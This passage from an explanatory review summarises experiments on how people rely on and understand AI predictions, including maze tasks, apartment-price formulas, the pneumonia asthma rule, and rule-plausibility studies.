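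- *Harder mazes.* Highlighting the route made no detectable difference to over-reliance on small or medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance on the largest ones, which had 50 squares on each side. It also raised accuracy there.
- *Harder explanations.* Some people got the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right") instead of a highlighted line. They over-relied more than people who saw the line, and about as much as people with no explanation.
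- *Obvious errors.* When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. This group had only 15 people, who faced about three wrong suggestions each, so the true rate could still be several per cent.
- *Higher pay.* Over-reliance was lower when each right answer earned 50 cents instead of one.

In the final study, people chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion and earning less for solving one with a highlighted route. They gave up about 17 more credits for the highlighted route on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions. This fits the idea that people value an explanation for the work it saves them.

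These experiments show that explanations can reduce over-reliance, but they used no learned model and the explanations were perfect. A route that stays inside the corridors proves that the exit is right, because the maze contains the answer. With the loan list, an officer can confirm within seconds that "approve" follows from the job rule, but a computer seldom applies a rule incorrectly, and the check does not tell her whether the applicant will repay.

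A readable model can still make some errors easy to find. If the list refuses someone for three missed payments, the officer knows which entry in the file to check, and she may find that one of the payments belongs to another customer. An explanation's usefulness therefore depends on whether it directs people to something they can check. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) draws a similar lesson from earlier experiments, in which people working with a model and its explanations rarely did better than both the model alone and people alone.

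### Meta-analyses and recent experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of more than 100 experimental studies. It expresses each result in standard deviations so that results from different tasks can be combined. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. We would expect this from the arithmetic of the loan list, because a stronger model leaves fewer errors for people to catch and more correct predictions for them to wrongly override.

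Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. From 420 papers, they estimated that people did better with AI than alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the much smaller set of results that also included the AI alone, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. People gained more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation (p = .002), but the researchers call this analysis exploratory because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. People could also do better than they would alone by blindly following a good model. The meta-analysis excluded simple predictive models and rule-based aids, so it provides little evidence about rule lists.

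Haag (2026), *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, is a meta-analysis of 27 articles on explanations in classification tasks. People given predictions and explanations did better than people with no support (4,589 participants), but only slightly better than people given predictions alone (7,706 participants). Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be smaller still. The type of explanation made no significant difference, whether it listed influential inputs, described a change that would alter the output or showed similar cases. Haag did not compare people who could read an entire model with people who could not.

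Individual experiments vary more. In *From Text to Trust*, analyses written by a language model did not significantly change accuracy or reliance when people predicted incomes and reoffending. Cau and Spano (2025) found that when the AI was wrong and had low confidence, explanations of single predictions reduced over-reliance among people who score low on need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, but increased it among people who score high. This is the opposite of what one might expect, so the finding needs replication before a bank designs different screens for different officers.

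Explaining a prediction by showing similar past cases may work better than Haag's average suggests. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues (not the group that studied GPT-4's explanations of itself) that used a random forest for incomes and a simple word-counting classifier for biographies. Showing people similar past cases was the only condition that improved overall performance in either task; highlighting influential inputs did not. If the past cases come with their true outcomes, people can check the model's prediction against them. A loan officer who sees that the two borrowers most like this applicant both defaulted has a reason to doubt "approve", even if she knows nothing about how the model works.

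Researchers have tested whether people can read readable models more often than whether people rely on those models appropriately. For example, *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tested a model that adds up one curve per input and uses a different curve when certain conditions hold. The 25 participants answered 83 per cent of the warm-up questions correctly, but they did not have to decide when to follow the model. The conclusion that explanations do little to improve calibration therefore rests mainly on studies of post-hoc explanations for models that nobody could read.

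### Whether calibration shows comprehension

People can calibrate their trust in a model without understanding it. Suppose an officer has never read the loan list but keeps a record of how its approvals turned out. She notices that half of the approved applicants with large debts have defaulted, so she stops following the list for applicants with large debts and follows it for everyone else. Her reliance is appropriate, but she could not work out the list's output for Mr Hale or explain why it refused him.

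In the study by Zhang and colleagues, displaying the model's confidence improved calibration as much among people who handed cases over without seeing its prediction as among those who saw it. The first group could not have been assessing the model's reasoning, because they did not know its answer. Some participants in the study by Bansal and colleagues simply followed the model whenever its confidence exceeded a threshold, such as 85 per cent. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), people who saw only percentages rated the more accurate of two models as more trustworthy.

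Understanding a model does not guarantee calibration either. The officer who memorised the list could predict every output and would still accept all 15 errors. In other cases, learning more about a model should leave reliance unchanged. Zhang and colleagues told half of their participants that the model ignored marital status, the most important input in the full version. Participants relied on this model about as much as on the full one, which was reasonable because the two had almost the same accuracy (83 and 84 per cent). A test of reliance therefore could not detect that the participants who were told about the missing input had learned something about how the model worked.

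Understanding a model should matter most where it has no track record. If the bank starts lending for the first time to people with debts of 300,000, the officer cannot use past results to predict how the list will treat them. Someone who has read the job rule can see that it will approve them after five years in a job, whatever they owe. Zhang and colleagues make the related point that a person with a good mental model of where an AI fails might not need a confidence score for every prediction. They acknowledge that they measured only behaviour, not what people believed about the model.

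To separate the effect of reading the printed list from that of a track record, an experiment could give the list to a random half of the officers and the same record and confidence scores to all of them. If the test included applicants unlike any in the record, a difference between the two groups in over-reliance or under-reliance would show what the list contributed. The officers would also have to predict some of the list's outputs, because a printed page of rules might make them more cautious even if they did not understand it.

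## Whether seeing inside a model helps people catch its mistakes

Rates of over-reliance and under-reliance summarise many decisions, but most of a bank's losses may come from a few applicants whom the loan list gets badly wrong. For example, the job rule approves the applicant with an income of 15,000 and debts of 300,000. In three of four large experiments on apartment prices, people who could see the model's formula corrected a serious error less than people who could not, although advocates of readable models often expect such models to help people detect serious errors.

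### Why people expect a visible model to help

*Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (2022) gives the usual view, which is that understanding a model through its weights makes problems with its performance and fairness easier to detect. The argument has three steps:

1. Someone who can see how a model works will understand how it arrives at its predictions.
2. Someone who understands this will recognise the cases it gets wrong.
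3. Someone who recognises a wrong prediction will replace it with a better one.

The first step can fail even when the display is accurate and simple. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) used decision trees and logistic regressions so that the explanations would be sure to match the models. It reports that people inferred things the explanations did not specify. For instance, a loan officer who reads "at least five years in the job: approve" might assume that the list has already dealt with debt.

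The second step requires knowledge of the world as well as of the model. The officer can't learn from the job rule that debts of 300,000 are dangerous for someone who earns 15,000. The third step requires a better answer than the model's, which participants in Zhang and colleagues' census experiments often lacked.

Before their first experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues noted that people who understand a model may follow it more closely, including when it is wrong. They expected that seeing the formula would help people correct the model's errors, but because of this concern they registered a prediction only that it would have an effect, without specifying the direction.

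### Four displays of the same predictions

The researchers released their results in 2018 and published them in 2021. In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 people on Mechanical Turk estimated the prices of flats on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a model trained on sales from 2013 to 2015. They saw eight facts about each flat: the number of bedrooms, bathrooms and total rooms, the floor area, the maintenance fee, the days on the market, and the distances to the subway and a school.

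The first experiment randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Four groups had a model, which used either two or all eight of the facts and had either a visible or a hidden formula. The fifth group had no model. The two-input formula was

price = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000.

For a two-bathroom flat of 1,240 square feet, this gives $700,000 + $1,240,000 − $260,000 = $1,680,000. The flat had sold for about $1.7 million.

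The eight-input model kept these three numbers and added weights for the other six facts. For the main comparisons, the researchers chose flats for which both models gave the same prediction when rounded to the nearest $100,000, so only the presentation differed between the four groups.

Participants first practised on ten flats, seeing the model's prediction and then the actual price of each. Then, for each of 12 new flats, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the selling price, all without feedback. The first ten of these 12 flats were ordinary and the last two were unusual. The researchers put the unusual flats last because people may trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake.

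### Predicting the formula and following it

The table gives the average results for the ordinary flats, in dollars.

| What people saw | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Gap between own estimate and model's prediction | Error in own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, visible formula | 132,000 | 155,000 | 233,000 |
| Eight inputs, visible formula | 261,000 | 164,000 | 248,000 |
| Two inputs, hidden formula | 206,000 | 144,000 | 232,000 |
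| Eight inputs, hidden formula | 239,000 | 151,000 | 234,000 |
| No model | – | – | 331,000 |

People who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing the model's predictions (p < 0.001), so the first step of the argument held for that formula, at least in the limited sense that people could simulate it. It did not hold for the eight-input formula, where an unplanned analysis found that people who could see all eight weights guessed worse than the other three groups.

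People who saw the simple formula did not follow the model significantly more closely than people given the hidden eight-input model (p = 0.5), though the researchers had predicted they would. The average gap between people's predictions and the model's differed by only about 4,000 dollars between the two groups, so a large benefit is unlikely.

The people who used the model would have done better by following it more closely. Its average error on the ten ordinary flats was about 180,000 dollars, while theirs was well over 230,000. They still did much better than people without a model.

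### The flat with three bathrooms

The twelfth flat was one that the researchers had made up. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the two-input formula gives

3 × 350,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 = 1,516,000 dollars.

For the same flat with one bathroom, the model would predict a price of 816,000 dollars. It therefore adds 700,000 dollars for the two extra bathrooms, although a buyer would probably prefer to have that space as living space.

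The error arises because each bathroom adds 350,000 dollars whatever the number of bedrooms. This probably matters little for ordinary flats, where extra bathrooms tend to come with extra bedrooms. The eight-input model has the same fault because it still adds a fixed amount for each bathroom, even though it gives bedrooms a separate weight.

The researchers were confident that the model's price for one flat was far too high, but they could not calculate how wrong anyone's estimate was because the flat had never been sold. People who could see a formula stayed closer to the model's price than people who could not (p = 0.003). The difference was modest, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

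The eleventh flat was a real one-bedroom, two-bathroom flat of 750 square feet that had sold for 649,000 dollars. The two-input model predicted 1,190,000 dollars, and the eight-input model about 1,100,000. Seeing a formula did not significantly change how far people's estimates were from the model's prediction, but it made their estimates less accurate (p < 0.001).

These two results are compatible because estimates $200,000 above and $200,000 below the model's price are equally far from it, but the higher estimate is much further from the true price.

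People with a model gave higher estimates for both unusual flats than people without one. Using the model made people less accurate on the eleventh flat, although it had made them more accurate on ordinary flats.

Psychologists call this the broken leg problem. A model may be very good at predicting who will go to the cinema this week, but someone who knows that a person has just broken a leg should ignore its prediction for that person. Participants with the two-input model were in a similar position. They could all see that the flat had one bedroom, and those shown the formula could also see that the model did not use this fact. Yet on average, those shown the formula corrected the model's price less than people who could not see how the model worked.

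### Lower prices, first estimates and a warning

The researchers had not expected this result, so they ran three more experiments to explain it. New York prices are so high that participants may have had little sense of what was reasonable. In the second experiment, 750 new people saw the same flats with prices divided by ten, close to the US median. People who saw the two-input formula were again best at guessing the model's predictions but followed them no more closely. People who saw either formula again corrected the price of the three-bathroom flat less (p < 0.001), this time by about a third of a standard deviation.

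The third experiment used New York prices again and measured weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the model's prediction. The 999 people in the analysis gave first estimates for all 12 flats before they knew anything about the model. They then saw the model's prediction for each flat and gave a final estimate. This time, seeing a formula made no significant difference to how well people corrected the price of either unusual flat (p = 0.337 and p = 0.847).

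The planned comparison of the visible two-input model with the hidden eight-input one again showed no significant difference in reliance. But across all four groups, people who saw a formula moved further towards the model. Their average weight of advice was 0.64, compared with 0.55 and 0.60 for the groups with hidden formulas (p = 0.001). In the first experiment, however, people who saw a formula had stayed slightly further from the model on ordinary flats (p = 0.016). Seeing the formula therefore had no consistent effect on how closely people followed the model when it was roughly right.

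People gave all their first estimates before seeing the model because a pilot study had shown that seeing it earlier could change those estimates. In the pilot, they saw it after their first estimate for the first flat. Those shown the two-input formula then began to give first estimates for later flats that were closer to the model's predictions, which they had not yet seen (p < 0.001). Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that these people had learned the prices per bathroom and per square foot and were using them. This could help people value ordinary flats, but they would also learn the model's mistake about bathrooms.

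The fourth experiment tested whether people were failing to notice that the flats were unusual. It had 800 participants and used only the two-input model. Half saw the formula. Half saw a message on the unusual flats that pointed out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account. Participants did not have to guess the model's prediction first. The researchers also added an even stranger flat, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 350 square feet. The table shows people's average estimates in millions of dollars.

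| Flat | Model's prediction | No message, visible formula | No message, hidden formula | Message, visible formula | Message, hidden formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet | 1.5 | 1.43 | 1.32 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| 350 square feet | 1.1 | 1.03 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

As before, people who saw the formula stayed closer to the model's price for both flats when they got no message (p < 0.001). The message lowered estimates in every group, and among people who got it, seeing the formula no longer had a significant effect for either flat (p = 0.996 and p = 0.101).

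For the larger flat, the gap between the visible and hidden groups disappeared. For the smaller one, it fell from about $110,000 to about $50,000, though people's estimates varied so much that the true remaining gap could be anywhere from zero to nearly $110,000. The message helped people correct the model, but it may not have removed all the harm from showing the formula.

### Information overload or anchoring

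Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations for the harm. One is anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they can see. In the first two experiments, people's guesses of the model's prediction stayed on the screen while they gave their own estimates. Someone with the two-input formula could work out that the model would predict about 1.5 million for the three-bathroom flat. People without a formula guessed lower, apparently because they assumed that the prediction would reflect the strange layout. They therefore saw a lower number while making their own estimates.

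Anchoring on guesses may have added to the harm in the first two experiments, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the harm returned in the fourth experiment, where nobody had made a guess that could act as an anchor. The model's prediction was still there, but both groups could see it. Anchoring would explain why the harm disappeared in the third experiment, where the number on the screen was the person's own first estimate, made without the model, so a visible formula could not have influenced it.

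The other explanation is information overload, meaning that a display full of numbers draws attention away from the flat, so people miss its unusual layout. This fits the findings that a message directing attention to the layout reduced the harm, and that there was no harm when people had already considered each flat without a model on the screen.

The researchers also point to the group that saw eight weights, which had the most to read. On ordinary flats, this group was worst at guessing the model's predictions, followed them least and made the least accurate estimates. But its error was only about 16,000 dollars larger than the best group's, or roughly 1 per cent of the average price. The eight-input formula also had a negative weight for total rooms, which may have looked like a mistake and made people distrust the model.

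If the amount of detail caused the harm, eight weights should have done more damage than two on the unusual flats. The number of inputs had no strong effect there, and the harm in the fourth experiment came from a formula with only three numbers. The formula may instead have made a strange price look justified. A price of 1.5 million dollars for a one-bedroom flat is surprising on its own, but less so to someone who can see that the formula adds 350,000 dollars for each of three bathrooms. A message about the layout could weaken that effect too. The experiments did not track eye movements or ask people to think aloud, so they cannot show whether people overlooked the layout or noticed it and accepted the price anyway.

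The researchers suggest training a second model to flag unusual cases, asking people for their own estimate first, and hiding the formula until someone asks for it. Warnings have the most direct support, but in the experiment every warning was correct and pointed to the facts people should look at. A real system would make mistakes. Suppose 10 of 1,000 flats are unusual, and a detector flags nine of them along with 5 per cent of the rest. Only nine of its roughly 59 warnings would be right. People might learn to ignore the warnings, or start to change predictions that were already good.

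### How far the result extends

The harm appeared in three large experiments with different participants, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the experiments tested only one kind of mistake. Each unusual flat had too many bathrooms for its single bedroom, and the model overpriced all of them. Seeing the formula might help more with another kind of error, such as a weight with the wrong sign.

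The participants were members of the public who used linear models for a few minutes in one domain. The researchers say that domain experts or data scientists might behave differently, as might people using decision trees or rule lists. Pay may also matter. Everyone in the first experiment earned $2.50 regardless of accuracy, whereas higher rewards reduced over-reliance in the maze experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues. A valuer whose firm loses money on bad estimates would have more reason to check the layout.

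The experiments also measured people's corrections but not their reasons for making them. Someone might lower the price of the three-bathroom flat because it sounds expensive, without realizing that the model values bathrooms too highly.

Other studies have had mixed results. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, lists one in which people with explanations caught a high share of a model's wrong decisions and another in which they caught about half. In a study of discriminatory decisions, people were 88.9 per cent accurate at detecting bias but 66.7 per cent accurate at describing it. These studies used different tasks and explanations, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

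In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people forecasting bicycle demand had lower average errors if they saw plots of how each input affected the model's predictions. This held whether they could change the predictions freely, slightly or not at all, but the paper presents it only as a descriptive trend. People can also have lower average errors without catching the model's serious mistakes. In the apartment-price experiments, having a model improved estimates for ordinary apartments but worsened them for an unusual one.

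People can sometimes correct a model without reading its formula. In *Comparables XAI* (2026), participants estimated a house's price using similar houses, each shown with the AI's prediction and the actual price. One participant noticed that the AI had underpriced all the similar houses and so gave a higher estimate than the AI did. Some people with technical backgrounds appreciated seeing the weights of a linear model, but others struggled to understand them. These observations come from individual participants, so they show that such corrections happen but not how often.

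### Reading the model before anyone uses it

A loan officer assessing an applicant has to notice a model's faults while doing another job. Someone who reads the whole model before the bank adopts it can look for faults deliberately, by asking what sort of applicant would get an absurd result. The researchers in the apartment-price study did this. They saw that the model gave bathrooms a large weight and designed apartments to exploit it, which they note would have been harder with a black box. Seeing the formula helped them find the error, although it made their participants less likely to correct it.

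A similar inspection may have prevented deaths. In the mid-1990s, a large American project trained models to estimate the risk that a patient with pneumonia would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home. One of the project's systems learned readable rules, including one that assigned a lower risk of dying to patients with a history of asthma (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*).

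The pattern in the records was real. Patients with both asthma and pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that followed the rule and treated them as low-risk might have sent them home without the care that had lowered their risk.

Neural networks were the project's most accurate models, but the researchers assumed that the networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They could have corrected the networks' predictions for asthma, but they had no easy way to find out what else might be wrong. For example, pregnant women might also have appeared to be at low risk because they received more intensive care. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could correct this by changing a single weight.

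Caruana and colleagues later trained a more flexible readable model on records from the project, which covered 14,199 patients. It has the form

log-odds of death = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆) + 10 terms for pairs of inputs,

where each f is a curve that a doctor can view as a graph. The model was slightly more accurate than logistic regression or a random forest. Its graphs showed the asthma pattern again, and they also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The 1990s project had not recognised these two patterns. Caruana and colleagues suspected that such patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, and recommended further investigation before anyone used the model.

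An invented case shows how much one term can matter. A patient with a 10 per cent risk of death has log-odds of about −2.2. If the asthma term subtracts 0.5, her log-odds fall to −2.7 and her predicted risk is

1 ÷ (1 + e^2.7) = 6.3 per cent.

If the hospital admits patients whose predicted risk is above 8 per cent, the asthma term is the only reason she is sent home. Deleting the term restores her predicted risk to 10 per cent. A specialist might want to raise it further, but the right amount cannot be estimated from the records, because most of the asthma patients in them had received intensive care. Withholding that care to find out would usually be unethical.

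Caruana (2022) later reported that the model also associated heart disease and an obstructed airway with lower risk. He points out that the same model could be good for a health insurer, which wants to predict patients' outcomes under usual care, but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. The usual test of accuracy would not expose the fault, because predicting that asthma patients will survive improves the model's score. To find the fault, someone had to see the rule linking asthma to lower risk and know, or find out, how hospitals treat people with asthma.

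*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that people who study how a model works should predict where it will fail and use those predictions to build difficult tests for that particular model. The one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms is a test of this kind. The paper does not compare how many faults people find with and without this approach.

### What an inspector can miss

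The pneumonia case shows that inspecting a model in advance can find a dangerous fault, but not how reliably. Caruana and colleagues report the suspicious patterns they noticed, and nobody knows how many they missed. The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted medical knowledge. If the model had greatly exaggerated the danger of a condition that really is dangerous, its graph would have looked reasonable.

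Inspection also becomes much harder as models grow. The pneumonia model had 56 terms, which a team of doctors could patiently go through one by one. The same paper describes a model with more than 4,000 terms that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. The researchers examined only the six most important terms for each of three patients. This helps explain individual predictions, but it could easily miss a dangerous term that matters only for other patients.

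Even a graph that someone does examine may be misleading. John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, warns that models which add up separate curves have several kinds of non-identifiability, meaning that different sets of curves can describe the same predictions. A simple example is

f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) = [f₁(x₁) + 1] + [f₂(x₂) − 1].

The two versions always give the same total, but the first input looks more dangerous in the second. Caruana and colleagues avoid this particular problem by making every curve average zero over the training data.

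Another kind of mistake, caused by inputs that usually occur together, is harder to avoid. If nearly all the asthma patients in the records also wheezed, the data could not show whether to attribute their low risk to asthma or to wheezing. A doctor might see a harmless graph for asthma and approve it, while the graph for wheezing wrongly showed a lower risk. Deleting the asthma term would then leave most asthma patients with the same misleadingly low score. John recommends caution in calling such models interpretable or suitable for safety-critical uses.

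A bank has an easier task with the loan list, because an analyst can read all four lines and check what each one leaves out. If she added a debt limit to the job rule, officers would no longer have to catch cases where it approves people with huge debts. She would need to know something about both lending and models, and technical training wouldn't guarantee that she read the list carefully, since data scientists also misread interpretability tools. Reading the list also wouldn't reveal errors in an applicant's file, such as another customer's missed payments, so an officer would still have to look for those case by case.

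## Feeling that one understands compared with tested understanding

Researchers often ask people whether they understand an explanation, or which of two versions they prefer. In several experiments that also tested people, these ratings were a poor guide to how well they did. Asking is the quickest method, though, and the answers matter to a bank that wants its loan officers to use the rule list.

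### What people report and what they can do

A claim that people find a model understandable may refer to any of these:

| What the researcher records | A question for the loan officer |
|---|---|
| Ease of use | How hard was the list to use, from 1 to 7? |
| Preference | Would you rather work with this list or with a decision tree? |
| Plausibility | Does it seem true that people with five years in a job repay their loans? |
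| Perceived understanding | How well do you understand how the list decides? |
| Confidence | How sure are you that the list refuses Mr Hale? |
| Tested comprehension | What does the list output for Mr Hale? |

Only the last question has an answer the researcher can mark. The marks also show whether the officer's confidence is justified. If she says she is 90 per cent sure of each of 50 answers, about 45 should be right.

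Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, draw similar distinctions. They call one model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases, more justifiable if it conflicts less with what they already know, and more plausible if they are more likely to accept it. One of their examples is a model that predicts the temperature will rise on odd-numbered days and fall on even-numbered ones. Anyone can apply it, but it has nothing to do with what people know about the weather. If a bank added an equally odd rule to the loan list, such as "application number ends in 7: refuse", officers would apply it almost perfectly without believing it.

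The income-and-debt rule has the opposite problem, because it is believable but easy to misread. It approves people with "income of at least 40,000 and debt below 10,000". In everyday English, "she invited friends and colleagues" includes friends who are not colleagues. An officer who reads the rule this way will think either condition is enough, and will expect the list to approve Mr Hale, who earns 45,000 but owes 12,000. Her reading fits what she knows about lending, so she has no reason to read the rule again.

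### When people prefer the larger model

Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) asked 100 students to compare models (decision trees and sets of rules) that several algorithms had learned from two small datasets, one on labour contracts and one on contact lenses. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, the students considered smaller models more understandable for contact lenses but larger ones more understandable for labour contracts. They also tended to find trees more understandable than rules.

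Allahyari and Lavesson attribute the difference between the datasets to prior knowledge. They expected the students to know something about employment but little about contact lenses, and suggested that extra steps and inputs may help people who understand the terms used in them. This is plausible, but the datasets could differ in many other ways. The comparisons also recorded only the students' opinions of the models, not how accurately they could use them.

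Experts can also find a model too short. In a 1993 study by Kononenko, which Fürnkranz and colleagues also describe, medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules for this reason. They preferred a model that showed a weight for every input, sorted into evidence for and against the conclusion.

A short rule can identify something without describing it well. A trunk is enough to tell an elephant from other animals, but someone who has never seen an elephant learns more from a description that includes its size, grey skin, tusks and large ears. Learning algorithms usually drop these extra conditions because they do not improve the predictions. A doctor may find the resulting rule incomplete because she thinks of a disease as a whole pattern of symptoms.

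### Choosing between a short rule and a long one

Fürnkranz and colleagues tested whether people find shorter rules more plausible. In five experiments on CrowdFlower, an online marketplace for small tasks, they collected 2,958 judgments from 390 people in the United States, Britain and Canada. They chose topics on which people could follow a rule but couldn't easily tell whether it was true: traffic accidents by country, quality of living in cities, film ratings and poisonous mushrooms.

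In the first experiment, participants saw a short and a long rule that covered about the same number of cases, and said which was more plausible and how strongly they preferred it. For example, one rule classified a mushroom as edible by its odour alone, while the other used its gills, stalk, ring and spore colour.

The researchers measured the relation between length and preference with Kendall's τ. Each judgment supplies two numbers, which are how many more conditions the first rule has than the second and how strongly the person prefers the first rule. Two judgments are in step if the one with the higher first number also has the higher second number, and out of step if it has the lower. Ignoring ties,

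τ = (pairs of judgments in step − pairs out of step) ÷ all pairs of judgments.

A positive value means that people tended to prefer longer rules, and a negative value means that they tended to prefer shorter ones.

| Subject | Rule pairs | Judgments | τ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | .226 |
| Quality of living | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | .002 |
| Films | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | .837 |
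| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | < .001 |

People preferred longer rules for two subjects and did not clearly prefer shorter ones for any. The p-values probably make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the analysis treats every judgment as independent even though the same person could judge several pairs. The result for mushrooms depends on only ten pairs of rules, so a few unusually convincing long rules could have produced much of it.

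### Why a longer rule may be more convincing

Fürnkranz and colleagues propose several psychological causes, some of which they tested.

Someone who misreads "and" as combining groups will think that each extra condition makes a rule apply to more cases, when it actually makes it apply to fewer. The researchers repeated the experiment for mushrooms and quality of living with added screening questions, in which participants had to reject a rule whose conditions no case could meet and prefer the other rule. Among people who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for quality of living (τ = −0.03) but remained for mushrooms (τ = 0.28). The share who failed the screening rose from 11 to 31 per cent for quality of living and from 13 to 44 per cent for mushrooms. Those who passed may have been more careful in general, so the change may not be due only to a better grasp of "and".

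*Judging by resemblance.* In a well-known experiment, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken woman who had cared about social justice as a student. 85 per cent of people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than a bank teller. This is impossible, because

P(A and B) ≤ P(A),

but the fuller answer sounds more like Linda. A rule with more conditions may likewise sound more like the thing it predicts.

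The comparison with Linda is imperfect. The extra detail about her is part of the claim being judged, and adding detail to a claim cannot make it more probable. But a rule's conditions are the evidence for its prediction, so adding conditions can make the prediction more reliable. For example, if 80 per cent of applicants with an income of at least 40,000 repay, the share might be 95 per cent among those who also owe less than 10,000. The rules in most pairs had nearly the same accuracy, but participants in the first experiment did not know this, so preferring the longer rule was not necessarily a mistake.

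*Neglecting sample size.* In another experiment, 40 people saw how many films each rule covered and how often it was right. One rule predicted bad ratings for English-language films and was right about 518 of 995 (52 per cent). A longer rule made the same prediction only for those released in 2010 and was right about 29 of 55 (53 per cent). The one-point difference means very little, because chance could easily shift a percentage based on 55 films by six or seven points. Across all the pairs of rules, people preferred those with higher percentages (τ = 0.24, p < .001), while the number of films made no significant difference (τ = −0.08, p = .361).

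In a separate task, people rated how relevant individual conditions or inputs were. For quality of living, participants tended to prefer the rule whose most relevant condition had the higher rating (τ = 0.31). For mushrooms, they tended to prefer the rule whose most relevant input had the higher rating (τ = 0.27), but slightly disfavoured rules with higher average relevance (τ = −0.11). Judging rules by their most relevant condition could favour long rules, because adding a condition can lower the average relevance but not the highest.

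A longer rule is more likely to mention a name people recognise, which could make the rule seem more plausible. The researchers estimated familiarity from how central each condition's Wikipedia article was in the network of links between articles, but found no significant relation between familiarity and plausibility.

Participants in these experiments never had to apply the rules. A bank that trained a model to produce plausible rules might therefore persuade more officers to accept them without making the rules easier to use correctly.

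### Ratings of explanations and simulation scores

In 2020, Hase and Bansal collected ratings of explanations alongside their simulation tests. The students in the study answered the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers told them to give this rating regardless of whether the prediction was right.

If the students could recognise helpful explanations, they should have done better on the counterfactual test after explanations they rated highly. Hase and Bansal found no clear evidence of this. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points (95 per cent interval, 640 responses). For income records, the interval was −2.6 to 5.3 points (515 responses). They point out that these results do not rule out a relation. Both intervals include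 gains of about five points per step, which would add up to a large difference over a seven-point scale.

The combined explanation, which put four methods together, shows the risk of relying on ratings. On the income records it had an average rating of 5.1, the second highest of the five methods, but it hardly improved students' accuracy. People may have liked the amount of information without being able to use it.

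Hong and Roth (2026) similarly found that when volunteers saw GPT-4's explanations, their confidence rose much more than their accuracy. In the apartment-price experiments, people could also state more confidence in one model's predictions without following them more closely.

### Trusting one explanation and doing better with another

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared ratings with performance on two tasks. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals, and the question was whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate. A simulated AI answered correctly 75 per cent of the time. It explained its answers for half of the meals with four photographs of plates it identified as similar, and for the other half with a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

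In one experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer, which is a form of forward simulation. In the other, participants judged the meals themselves. Of the 102 people in that analysis, 65 saw the AI's answers with explanations, 19 saw only its answers and 18 worked without the AI. The table covers the people who saw explanations. Trust is their average rating on a five-point scale.

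| Task | Measure | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the AI's answer | Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Predict the AI's answer | Trust | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Predict the AI's answer | Preferred by | 62% | 38% |
| Judge the meal | Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Judge the meal | Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Judge the meal | Trust | 3.44 | 3.68 |
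| Judge the meal | Preferred by | 37% | 63% |

When people judged meals themselves, they trusted and preferred the AI that listed ingredients over the one that showed similar plates. But they accepted its wrong answers 52 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for the AI that showed similar plates (p = .01). A designer who chose the explanation these people trusted more would have left more errors uncorrected.

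People's preferences also reversed between the tasks. Buçinca and colleagues suggest this is because the prediction task forces people to study the explanations, whereas someone judging a meal can ignore them. People found the ingredient list more demanding in the prediction task. When judging meals, they may have skipped checking it, and may also have taken a more demanding explanation as a sign of competence.

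To look into this, the researchers asked 11 people to think aloud while judging meals. Eight preferred the similar plates, as most people had in the prediction task. Having to talk about the explanations may have made them pay more attention, which would mean thinking aloud changes the behaviour it is supposed to reveal. But 11 people are too few to establish this.

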